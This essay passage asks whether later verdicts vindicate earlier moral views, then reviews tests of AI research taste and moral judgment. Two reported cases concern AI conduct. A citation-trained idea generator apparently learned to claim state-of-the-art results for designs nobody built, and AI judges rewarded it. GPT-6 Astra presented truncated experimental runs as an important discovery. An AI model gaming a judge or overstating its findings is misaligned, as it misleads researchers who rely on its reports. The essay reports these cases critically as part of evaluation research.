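Requiring all affected parties to take part does not remove the need for a prior moral view, because somebody has to decide who is affected in a way that matters. A planter in 1833 could have accepted the requirement and meant only the owners, the merchants and the Treasury. Caged hens, newborn babies and people who will live a century from now can't take part in any discussion. Participation isn't always necessary either, since Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 even though cattle could not take part in the debate.

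The evidence that wide participation leads to better moral views comes from very few cases. Anderson relies heavily on the abolition of slavery, and her three post-slavery societies are not independent, since people in Jamaica and the United States knew what had happened in Haiti. She also chose a change that nearly everyone now approves of. If we examined only the end of slavery, a method that had produced as many moral disasters as successes would look just as good as a reliable one.

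The American campaign against alcohol is a less favorable case. It was a mass movement that borrowed many of the abolitionists' techniques and brought many women into politics before they could vote in most states. It led to a national ban in 1920, which the country repealed in 1933. In the interview with Cushing, Anderson grants that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and suggests asking whether a movement is speaking truth to power. The prohibitionists thought they were doing so, because they were fighting the brewers and saloon owners.

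A fairer test of Anderson's proposal would start from a list of moral changes chosen without regard to whether we like them. Historians could record how many of the people affected took part in each change, and whether experience changed anyone's mind. They would still have to decide which changes were for the better, and most would be relying on moral views inherited from the side that won.

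## Do the verdicts of later generations vindicate earlier moral views?

A popular argument for utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally, also has the weakness of relying on the views of the side that won. Utilitarianism's early defenders held many opinions that were eccentric at the time and are now widespread. Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish slavery, protect animals by law and stop punishing homosexuality. In 1867 John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons to let women vote on the same terms as men. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, helped found a college for women in 1871. The argument is that if their method led them to conclusions that most people took another century to reach, perhaps we should trust it on open questions.

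### Bentham, Mill, Sidgwick and Kant

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looks in *Future-proof ethics* for a way of making decisions that will still seem good in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress. He thinks most people get their moral intuitions from those around them, and so share the mistakes of their time. He would rather pick a few principles that have survived a lot of scrutiny and derive everything else from them. He compares this to physics, where anyone can guess roughly how a vase will fall off a desk, but the law of gravitation works better for unfamiliar cases.

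His first principle is that we should weigh all benefits and harms on one scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh a large harm. His second is that anyone who can feel pleasure or suffer counts. Together they imply that factory farming could be among the most important problems in the world. Karnofsky cites Bentham as a sign that this sort of ethics tends to be "ahead of the curve", but he has reservations about this point and does not fully endorse the system.

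The record looks less clear once we include the failures and a rival to utilitarianism. Immanuel Kant, whom utilitarians often use as a contrast, held that we must always treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means, whatever the consequences.

| | Views that are now widely accepted | Views that are now widely rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Abolish slavery; decriminalise homosexuality; protect animals | Keep prisoners under constant watch in a "Panopticon" |
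| Mill | Votes for women; freedom of speech | "Vigorous despotism" for colonies such as India |
| Sidgwick | Higher education for women | Little objection to British imperialism |
| Kant | Colonial conquest is unjust; states should form a federation for peace | Some races are inferior (a view he softened late in life); women should not vote; we owe nothing directly to animals |

Bentham spent some twenty years trying to get the Panopticon built, a circular prison in which a hidden inspector could watch any inmate at any moment. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years. Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that Europeans who landed in America or Africa counted the inhabitants as nothing, and he condemned the wars and famines that followed. Bentham opposed the death penalty and Mill defended it in Parliament in 1868, so the utilitarians can't all have been right about it.

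The utilitarians still have a better record than Kant, but there are only three of them. If each had an even chance of ending up on the side that later won, all three would do so by luck one time in eight. We also noticed utilitarianism because of its record. Among ten schools with three founders each, the chance that at least one has a perfect record by luck is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The three also didn't reach their views independently, since Mill was brought up on Bentham's theory and Sidgwick learned it largely from Mill.

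We may also remember these utilitarians because their causes succeeded. James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian judge, published a book in 1873 attacking Mill's views on liberty and the equality of women, and he seldom appears on lists of utilitarian pioneers.

Another possibility is that Bentham and Mill were lucky to be born in England. In 1751 William Hogarth published engravings of a boy who tortures animals and grows up to be a murderer, and in 1776 the clergyman Humphry Primatt published a book against cruelty to animals. Bentham's famous remark that the question is whether animals can suffer came thirteen years later. Mary Wollstonecraft defended the rights of women in 1792, before Mill was born. But this doesn't entirely excuse Kant, because his friend Theodor von Hippel, the mayor of Kant's city, Königsberg, published a book calling for women's civil rights, also in 1792.

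Bentham's essay on homosexuality, written around 1785, is much better evidence than the general list. He wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a good reason to punish it so severely, and that he could find none on the principle of utility. The theory therefore seems to have helped him reach his conclusion, instead of merely supplying reasons for what he already felt. The essay also didn't bring about the change he argued for, because it remained unpublished until 1978, eleven years after England had partly decriminalised sex between men. Still, this is only one case, and we picked it knowing how it turned out. A fair test would apply Bentham's method to all the disputed questions of 1785 without knowing how they turned out. We can't do that, though a language model trained only on older texts might come closer.

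### Why the past always looks worse

Even with a long record of successes, a more basic problem would remain, which is that we decide what counts as a success. Imagine a society whose opinions change entirely at random. It faces a hundred moral questions, each with two possible answers, and in any century it has a 30% chance of changing its mind on each one. The people alive today agree with themselves on all hundred. On average, they agree with the society of one century ago on 70, two centuries ago on 58, and three centuries ago on 53.

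To later generations, history looks like a climb towards the truth that speeds up as it nears the present. If people three centuries ago could have looked ahead, they would have seen a decline. Some people in the past will have happened to share many of today's opinions, so they will look like visionaries.

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by moral progress he means changes the reader considers improvements, not whatever changes happen to occur. They may be improvements because they get closer to an objective truth or because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. He doubts that morality is objective, but he cares what he would think after learning and reflecting more, just as someone who thinks taste in art is subjective may still want to develop better taste. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality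 was more than a random change, and admits he has little to offer those who don't.

This explains why someone might want their ethics to be future-proof. But if we count only the changes we consider improvements, later generations can never show that we were wrong. Suppose that people in 2200 have banned meat. A vegetarian today would call that progress, and a cattle farmer would call it a fad. If people in 2200 have gone back to torturing suspects, both would say that society has regressed. To learn anything from the verdicts of later generations, we need a way to recognise improvements that doesn't depend on whether we agree with them.

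### Did people learn something, or only change their minds?

Anderson proposes to meet this need by judging the process that changed people's minds instead of the view they ended up with. This works well for the end of the European witch trials, in which courts executed some 40,000 to 50,000 people. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned women, argued that anyone would confess to witchcraft under torture. A judge who wanted to burn real witches and spare the innocent could accept this argument without giving up any of his moral views. By contrast, whatever we think of Catholicism, the conversions of French Protestants in the 1680s are no evidence for it, because Louis XIV quartered soldiers in their homes until they converted.

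Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, makes a similar distinction between learning and a succession of opinions. She expects people in the future to be appalled by our prisons and call centres, but she doesn't conclude that moral views are only fashions. She counts one set of beliefs and practices as better than another if moving to it would amount to learning. Some societies, for example, look after old people within the family and others in care homes, and she doubts that humanity could learn that one system is better. But she thinks we have learned, through discussion, observation, protest and experiment, that slavery is wrong. She argues that it must therefore have been wrong in the ancient world too, since otherwise we would have learned nothing about it.

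A sceptic could answer that perhaps we have learned nothing. Wilson finds this plainly false, but whether we have learned anything is the point in dispute. Her account is more useful for raising the historical question of how people learned, and what arguments, religion, protests and novels contributed. Answering that takes evidence, because people can sincerely believe they have learned something when they haven't. For example, many Americans who supported compulsory sterilisation in the 1920s thought they were following the latest science.

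Anderson stresses that abstract arguments failed to persuade slaveholders, which counts against Karnofsky's strategy of reasoning from a few well-chosen principles. But she and Karnofsky could both be partly right. Bentham reasoned his way to an unpopular conclusion about homosexuality, but he earned no income from the existing laws. Principles may help people with nothing at stake much more than they help slaveholders, who can always find a reason why the principle doesn't apply to them.

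### "I'll be glad I did it"

People also pass verdicts on their own earlier choices. Mill's test for comparing two pleasures is to ask competent judges who have experienced both. This assumes that experience makes people better judges, but it may also change what they want. Suppose 100 people move from a city to a village, and five years later 80 of them say that village life is better. This is weak evidence for villages if 80 of 100 people who moved the other way now prefer the city, because most people in both groups have probably just got used to where they live. But if only 20 of the second group preferred the city, 80% of each group would favour the village, and habit could not explain that.

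Mill knew that some people who have experienced the higher pleasures settle for lower ones. He called the capacity for higher pleasures "a very tender plant" and said these people had lost it. That may be true of some of them, but the test can't fail if we disqualify every judge who gives the unwelcome answer.

Bernard Williams thought that only later success could justify certain choices. His example is a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children to paint in Tahiti though he cannot know whether he will become a great artist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Williams's conclusion that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Failure would show that Gauguin was wrong if he painted for years and turned out to have no great gift, but not if he injured his hand on the voyage, because then he would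 never find out whether he was right.

A mathematician who gives years to an unproved idea is in much the same position. Hamilton could not have known in 1843 whether quaternions would justify spending the rest of his life on them. But we don't usually say that drunk drivers who get home safely were right to drive, so a good outcome can't always justify the decision. In *Decisió, justificació i retrospectivitat*, Rosell separates whether Gauguin's choice was rational from whether it was moral. Rosell mostly agrees with Williams, and holds that what happens after a choice can be relevant to judging whether it was moral as well as whether it was rational. If so, we have to ask how the choice turned out for everyone it affected. The paintings were little comfort to the family Gauguin had left, and Williams accepted that Gauguin might have no way of justifying himself to them.

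The philosopher Elizabeth Harman shows in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) that even a reasonable and well-informed later verdict can be a bad guide. She describes reasoning well when she decided to work on a paper instead of going to a film, because she knew she would be glad of it the next day. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby knows that if she waits, she will get a better education and be a more capable mother. She also knows that if she has the baby now, she will love it and will not wish she had waited. It would be a mistake to conclude, by the same reasoning, that she should have the baby now.

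The mother's later feeling is neither irrational nor based on false information. In Harman's view, she can reasonably prefer the life that includes her child while admitting that things would have gone better overall if she had waited. Her reason is her love for that child, a love she doesn't yet have at fourteen. Harman therefore rejects the principle that we should prefer something now if we know we will reasonably prefer it later, when our knowledge and judgment are no worse.

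A similar principle may hold for beliefs. If I learn that better evidence will convince me tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today, because on both days I am trying to find out the same fact. But coming to love someone new can change what it is reasonable to want.

If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman gives a counterexample to breaking the tie by picking the choice that would make her more glad. A mother of four who is barely coping knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She will be passionately glad of the child if she has it, but only mildly satisfied with her prudence if she doesn't. Harman leaves open the stricter rule that we should do something if we would be glad of it afterwards *and* would regret not doing it. None of these cases counts against that rule, which resembles the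 check on people who moved in both directions between city and village.

Harman's most disputed example is a deaf baby whose parents are considering a cochlear implant, which would enable the child to hear. Many deaf adults are glad that nobody cured them, and some conclude that nobody should cure deaf babies. Harman thinks their gladness is entirely reasonable but doesn't support this conclusion, because it depends on characters and friendships that deafness has shaped, which a baby doesn't have yet. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who sees no inconsistency in being glad of one's own disability and choosing to spare one's children from it. Harman also believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people deny, but her objection to the argument from gladness doesn't rely on this.

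Harman holds that being glad of a choice afterwards is usually a sign that it was a good one, but not always. The gladness may come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can still learn from what parents tell her, and addresses the worry that parents are unreliable because they are glad their children exist. It may help to ask parents a different question. For example, a woman who had a baby at fourteen can't wish her child away, but she can say whether she would want her daughter to do the same.

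Whole societies have attachments of this kind. Few people in England wish the Norman Conquest had never happened, since without it neither they nor the English language as they know it would exist. This does not vindicate William the Conqueror, whose army burned crops and villages across the north in the winter of 1069. When citizens of a country founded by conquest say they are glad of its history, they may be expressing love for what they have rather than judging that the conquest was right.

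### Are societies converging on the truth?

In the imaginary society whose opinions change at random, about nine of the thirty views that changed in one century would change back in the next. Real history seems to have a more consistent direction. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) notes that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Over the past two centuries, every country has outlawed slavery, and about half of all countries have become democracies. Torture and wars of conquest have become much less respectable.

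Huemer argues that these changes are no accident, because they have gone in the same direction for centuries, have affected nearly every society and fit together. They all reflect what he calls liberalism, the view that people are moral equals whose dignity deserves respect, and that gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong. Biological evolution is far too slow to explain changes such as the decline of racism in America in the 1960s.

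Huemer's own explanation is that liberalism is true, and that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they do in mathematics. On his account, nobody has to see very far ahead, because in every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors. These people tend to write books or hold office. John Locke, for instance, argued in the 1680s for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Once his view had become normal, later reformers could extend toleration to atheists. Huemer compares this to science, in which societies started with many different false theories and gradually came to agree.

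Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains the same trend without appealing to moral truths. Most people dislike being beaten or ordered about, so they demand better treatment when they are strong enough to get it. Cofnas draws on anthropologists who think early hunter-gatherers overthrew domineering leaders and lived in fairly equal bands. After the invention of farming, rulers with armies were much harder to overthrow, and people have slowly won back some of that equality since. As life gets safer, people also become less used to violence and sympathise more easily with strangers. Natural selection gave us self-interest and sympathy whether or not they lead to moral truth, so Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its rivals.

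This account fits much of the history, since women led the campaign for women's votes and colonised peoples led the campaigns for independence. It is less damaging to constructivists than to Huemer, because they don't think moral truth is independent of what people want. If a rule is right only when everyone subject to it could reasonably accept it, the fact that people resist slavery whenever they can is directly relevant to whether slavery is wrong. Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, also accepts that moral progress has occurred but attributes it to cultural evolution and denies that realism can explain it.

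Growing wealth is another possible cause of the changes in values. Huemer objects that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure without being at all liberal. But the economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, points out that wealth can affect a society without having the same effect on individuals within it. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. Hanson thinks that wealth explains the changes much better than a slow discovery of moral truth does. He also doubts that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. If he is right, they have changed without converging.

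We can partly test whether liberal values are knowledge by looking at countries that become poorer. People don't forget during a depression that germs cause disease, so liberal values should also survive hard times reasonably well if they are knowledge. The United States kept its democracy through the 1930s, but Germany lost its own and used more than 12 million forced labourers during the Second World War.

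The number of countries that have abolished slavery also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they did not decide separately. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it used treaties, payments and warships to make other countries do the same. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the historian Christopher Brown holds that a lasting movement to abolish slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, although people in many civilisations questioned slavery and slaves often rebelled. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces that movement to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. If any thoughtful society would eventually see that slavery is wrong, we would expect several such movements to have arisen.

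A realist can reply that modern science also developed mainly in one part of the world and then spread. But a Japanese astronomer who read about Jupiter's moons in a Dutch book could look for them through a telescope, whereas a government that abolished slavery because a British warship was in its harbour had not checked whether slavery was wrong.

### What would count as vindication?

Copying, habit and self-interest can all make a mistaken view look vindicated. A later verdict deserves more weight if people reached it independently, if they moved towards it as they learned more and did not move back, and if even people whose interests it harmed came to agree.

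The Golden Rule is a fairly good example of independent agreement. Confucius taught a version of it around 500 BC, and the Jewish teacher Hillel gave nearly the same one about five centuries later, almost certainly without having heard of Confucius. But the rule decides few cases on its own, and people who taught it tolerated slavery for a very long time.

Moral views that changed after people learned more, and did not change back, are easier to find on narrower questions, such as whether doctors should hide a fatal diagnosis. In 1961 about 90% of the doctors who answered a survey at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In the late 1970s, 97% of the doctors who answered the same questions at a hospital in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell them. Many of the earlier doctors had feared that the truth would destroy patients' hope, a prediction that experience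 can test. American doctors have not gone back to routine concealment. But cancer treatment had also improved, which made the news easier to give, so not all of the change came from learning how patients react.

The best answer to Cofnas's point about self-interest is that people sometimes agree to a change even though they lose by it. In 1959 Swiss men voted by two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 they voted by nearly two to one in favour, although this roughly halved the weight of each man's vote. Outside influence played a part, since women in most of Europe had been voting for decades and the Swiss government was embarrassed to be so late. But no one forced the men to agree, and they had little to gain. The men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, still refused to let women vote on cantonal affairs in 1990, and Switzerland's highest court had to overrule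 them.

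## Can an AI's research taste be tested by what later succeeded?

In a *time-split test*, we give an AI model only material from before a chosen date and score its answers by what happened afterwards. For recent scientific research, this comes close to judging without hindsight, which nobody can do for the moral debates of 1785.

### How a time-split test works

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, built a set of more than 30,000 questions on this principle. In one task, AI models forecast which papers about language technology other researchers will cite most. It has five steps:

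1. Fix a date. Ye and colleagues mostly used January 2025, by which time the training data of nearly all their models had ended.
2. Give the model earlier evidence, in this case papers from three conferences between 2021 and 2024, with their abstracts, authors and citation counts.
3. Disconnect the model from the internet, so that it can't look up the answer.
4. Show it four papers from the same conference in 2025 and ask which will get the most citations.
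5. Wait, and then count. Ye and colleagues used Google Scholar's figures from November 2025.

Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues call the method "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the citations, but they only roughly indicate an idea's quality.

The choice of date matters because the outcome may already be in a model's training data. Any recent language model has been trained on text saying that the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the design behind most such models, so calling that paper promising is no evidence of taste. Ye and colleagues tested for this effect by asking models which of four levels of recognition a conference had given a paper, from ordinary acceptance to best paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 47% of the papers from before the cutoff and 30% of the later ones. Memorization is an obvious explanation,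 but the later papers may also have been harder, and some other models did better on them. The best of the eleven models got 34% of the later papers right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Awards are also a doubtful measure of later success. A committee hands them out within months, so they are more like a second opinion.

### Learning taste from citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, by a team based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a way to train a model on such outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards usually come from human raters or an answer key. The Fudan team based its rewards on citations, which researchers had made for their own reasons, and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

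The team defines a paper's potential impact as the number of citations we should expect it to receive over all time:

I(p) = the limit, as N grows, of E[c₁] + E[c₂] + … + E[c_N],

where E[c_t] is the expected number of new citations in year t. Nobody can observe this, so in practice they counted the citations so far. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the arXiv website up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time. They kept a pair if one paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 30 and 20 citations would qualify. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

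The model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The training subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.6, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets −1.7, which makes it less likely. When all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that pair.

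The team asked the model every question twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that always picks the first paper scores zero, and one that flips a coin each time scores 25%. One that picks the same paper in both orders, but is right only by chance, scores 50%.

The table shows the results for the larger of two versions based on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

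| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same years as the training papers | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers from September to December 2025, after the original model's release | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Biology papers from a different website | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Which paper peer reviewers scored higher | 76.8 | 88.5 |
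| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The second and third rows are the time-split tests, where the gains are about a percentage point smaller than the gain on older papers. The model had therefore learned something that carried over to papers it could not have read. Some of what it learned also carried over to other fields, though less well.

Its lead over other models is less impressive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test without any special training, 1.1 percentage points behind. The smallest model improved the most, from 5.3% to 61.9%. But a consistent model with no insight would score 50%, so much of that improvement may only mean that the model's answers stopped depending on the order of the papers.

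The questions were also fairly easy. In the first test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. A researcher choosing between two promising projects seldom faces such a clear difference, and has no abstract to read, which would usually mention whether the idea worked.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to remove this advantage. They took computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model extract each one's research goal and main idea, but not its results. They sorted the papers into five levels by average citations per year, from almost none to at least 40, and trained a model to predict a paper's level from its goal and idea. The model chose the correct level 48% of the time and was within one level 91% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the correct level 28%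 of the time.

This is closer to the judgment a researcher has to make, but the training and test papers come from the same years, so it isn't a time-split test. The underlying model's training data probably covered many of the test papers and what became of them, and a famous idea is still recognizable after the title and results are removed.

### From judging ideas to proposing them

Each team then used its judge to train a second model that proposes ideas. The Fudan team's Scientific Thinker reads a highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. It writes several, and Scientific Judge compares each pair. An idea's reward is the share of the others that it beats, so an idea that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7.

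Three other AI models then voted on whether the trained model or the original had the better idea. The larger trained model won 81.5% of the time, and 83% when the starting papers came from after the training period. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also reports results for another copy, trained using a judge that had learned nothing from citations. That copy won 73% of the time on the first test and 70.5% on the second. With no training, we would expect about 50%. So most of the improvement came from training to satisfy an AI judge, and learning from citations added 8.5 points on the first test and 12.5 on the second.

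Kale and colleagues trained their generator and judge on separate sets of papers, to make it harder for the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes. The generator proposed four ideas for each research goal and learned to favour those with higher predicted citations. The researchers showed other AI models the goal, the original paper's idea and the generated idea, and asked whether the generated one was impactful by comparison. The share that a majority of these models judged impactful rose from 31% to 52%.

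The approval rate depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1 approved of 82% of the trained generator's ideas, while the newer GPT-5.1 approved of only 20%. All the judges preferred the trained generator to the original, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

One of the published examples suggests that the generator may have learned to make ideas sound successful. The goal was to stop people from fooling face-recognition systems with photographs or masks. The untrained model described a fairly standard design. The trained model named its design and several components, and wrote that the design achieves state-of-the-art performance on two datasets with far fewer labelled examples, although nobody had built it. The evaluation still counted the idea as impactful and praised its technical detail.

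Neither team carried out any of the generated ideas, and both acknowledge this limitation. Their results therefore depend on AI judges, which there is some reason to doubt. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better, so a model can learn this kind of taste too. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to prefer cautious ideas.

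### What do citations reward?

A model trained on citations will learn whatever attracts them, including fashion, fame and the size of a field. The three citation tests control for these to different degrees.

The Fudan team handles differences between fields best because it compares papers only within a subfield. Ye and colleagues compare papers from the same conference and year. Kale and colleagues adjust for a paper's age but not its field, so their model could score well by rating papers on deep learning above papers on logic, which get fewer citations.

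The effect of fame is harder to remove. In one of the Fudan team's examples, Scientific Judge correctly predicted that a training method called Group Sequence Policy Optimization would get more citations than a paper posted a week later. Its stated reason was that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. But the method came from Alibaba's own Qwen team, whose models are widely used, and that probably helped too. Scientific Judge is not given authors' names, though it might recognise the style or subject of a well-known group. The team therefore tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the model had not merely learned to prefer famous authors or popular topics. Ye and colleagues have no such check, and their models are given the names.

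The last two rows of the table help show what Scientific Judge learned. Peer reviewers usually score a paper before it has gathered many citations, so agreement with them is fairly good evidence that the model had learned to recognise more than popularity. (The test used only papers from the top and bottom tenths of the scores, which are the easiest to tell apart.) The team also counts the result for online attention as a success, since the model had not trained on it. But that result also gives some reason for worry, because the measure is based on news stories, social media and the like, and a model that has learned to recognise what gets noticed would do well on it.

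Even the time-split tests let in some information from after the cutoff. The citation counts that Ye and colleagues supplied for older papers date from October 2025. The Fudan team's training pairs seem to use counts from about December 2025, the date given in the model's instructions. A paper from 2023 may have been ranked above the other paper in its pair because of citations from 2025, so the model could learn what was in fashion in 2025 before judging papers from that year. A stricter test would count only citations made before the cutoff.

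None of the tests does much to account for slow recognition. Ye and colleagues counted citations within months of the conferences, and the Fudan team counted citations of its 2025 papers in July 2026. By the team's own definition of impact, Haar's 1910 paper on building functions out of steps should beat nearly all its contemporaries, but it would have lost such a comparison for decades. Kale and colleagues allow up to sixteen years, but their model's training data may already include information about the papers they use. With ordinary language models, the longer we wait for the outcome, the more likely the next model's training data is to include it.

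So far, the forecasts haven't influenced the outcomes, because nobody used them to decide what to work on or cite. That would change if funders used Scientific Judge, since the projects it rated highly would get more money and so produce more papers. To keep testing it, funders could fund a random sample of the projects it rejected and see how they did.

### Tests that don't count citations

In engineering, we can sometimes measure directly whether an idea works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a way of improving how AI systems learn, and compared the results with a method from a human paper that the models had not seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands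 of dollars' worth of computing.

Fashion and persuasive writing cannot raise this score. But a low score could come from choosing a poor idea or from carrying out a good one badly. The test also uses only one human method so far.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

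In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra misjudged a finding from a small experiment it ran on other AI models. It allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. In the same round, AI systems did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgment.

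These results are compatible with Scientific Judge's high scores, because picking the more popular of two papers by other people is a different skill from noticing which of your own results is a mistake. Researchers need the second skill at least as much. Epoch's staff were partly applying their own standards of good work, so their grades are less independent than a measured gain. Still, anyone can see that a run that was cut short is weak evidence of a model's ability.

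Choosing a question also seems to be harder for AI models than planning how to answer it. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes a blind comparison of AI models' proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs won 93% of the time. But no OpenAI model won half the time at choosing what to study, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder. This too is a test of present opinion, since nobody yet knows which of the questions will prove fruitful.

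### What about mathematical taste?

None of these tests has a model predict which definition or conjecture will prove fruitful. The closest is the mathematics portion of the Fudan team's test, where the larger Qwen3 model improved from 79.9% to 89.7%, its highest score in any field. On mathematics papers from 2025, it improved from 77.9% to 86.5%.

However, it may not have learned much about mathematics. The team trained two versions of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, one on all fields and one on computer science alone. On the mathematics pairs, the first scored 86.8% and the second 87.3%. The second version therefore learned to pick out successful mathematics papers from training on computer science alone. It may have relied on a real virtue that the two fields share, such as a result that applies to many problems, or on something as shallow as a confident abstract.

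The mathematics papers from 2025 are also an unrepresentative sample. Few had a large citation lead by July 2026, so the team accepted a lead of 12 citations instead of the 32 it required in physics and computer science, and still found only 104 pairs. Most mathematical work is cited much more slowly, so the test favours the small part of mathematics that is cited quickly.

A test for conjectures would be easier to build now than a year ago, because AI systems have settled several open problems since the summer of 2026. We could give those problems to a model whose training ended before then and ask it to put a probability on each answer. This would test how well the model judges whether a conjecture is true, but not whether it is worth making. For that we would have to ask a different question, such as whether people would still use the reductions from a hypothesis like the one on 3SUM after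 somebody refuted it.

For concepts, we need an outcome other than citations, because mathematicians soon stop citing the source of a definition that everyone uses. We could instead count how many later theorems in other fields use a given concept by looking at computer-checkable proofs, which have to specify every definition they rely on. We would have to leave out theorems that people or AI systems produced only to show off the concept.

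The test would also have to cover decades. A model trained only on text from before 1980 could assess Haar's paper without exposure to wavelets, and we could see whether it ranked that paper above others of the same age. But it would have far less mathematics to learn from than today's models, so if it failed, we might not know whether the cause was poor taste or too little training data.

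## How could an AI's moral judgment be tested without an answer key?

Citations are a crude measure, but researchers can at least count them. If an AI system advises a man to take the car keys from his father, who has early-stage dementia, no later count will show whether the advice was good. But we can test how well an AI system anticipates changes in moral opinion, whether its verdicts are consistent, and how people fare when they follow its advice.

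### Nine centuries of moral opinion

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, the first framework for testing AI systems against the history of moral opinion. They worry that systems trained on today's opinions will repeat them to users and so entrench today's mistakes. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it English, from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's text, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of their time.

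To measure a model's values, Qiu and colleagues put 5,104 questions to it, for example about which of two moral rules to follow when they conflict. They condense the answers into 19 scores, and treat two models as close if their scores show a similar pattern. An AI system then faces three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, it learns the preferences of each century in turn and has to match them.
- In PG-Predict, it gets the same information but earns more for matching the values of later centuries.
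- In PG-Coevolve, the stand-ins for the public also learn from the AI system, and the score depends on how close the public comes to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method is to retrain the AI system on each century's preferences as they arrive. Qiu and colleagues compared this with methods that first project the recent trend forward. If approval of a practice fell from 80% to 60% over the last century, a straight line puts it at 40% in the next. On PG-Predict, the simplest method, which makes no predictions, scored highest at 31.7, and the best trend-based method scored 31.3. On PG-Coevolve, a trend-based method scored higher, by 39.0 to 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins seem to reflect historical changes in values only to a limited degree.

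Larger differences would also have been hard to interpret, for two reasons. Scoring by later values treats whatever came later as progress. And the stand-ins for medieval people are modern models, which had already been trained on accounts of the abolition of slavery before Qiu and colleagues trained them on medieval texts.

### Models that have never read about the present

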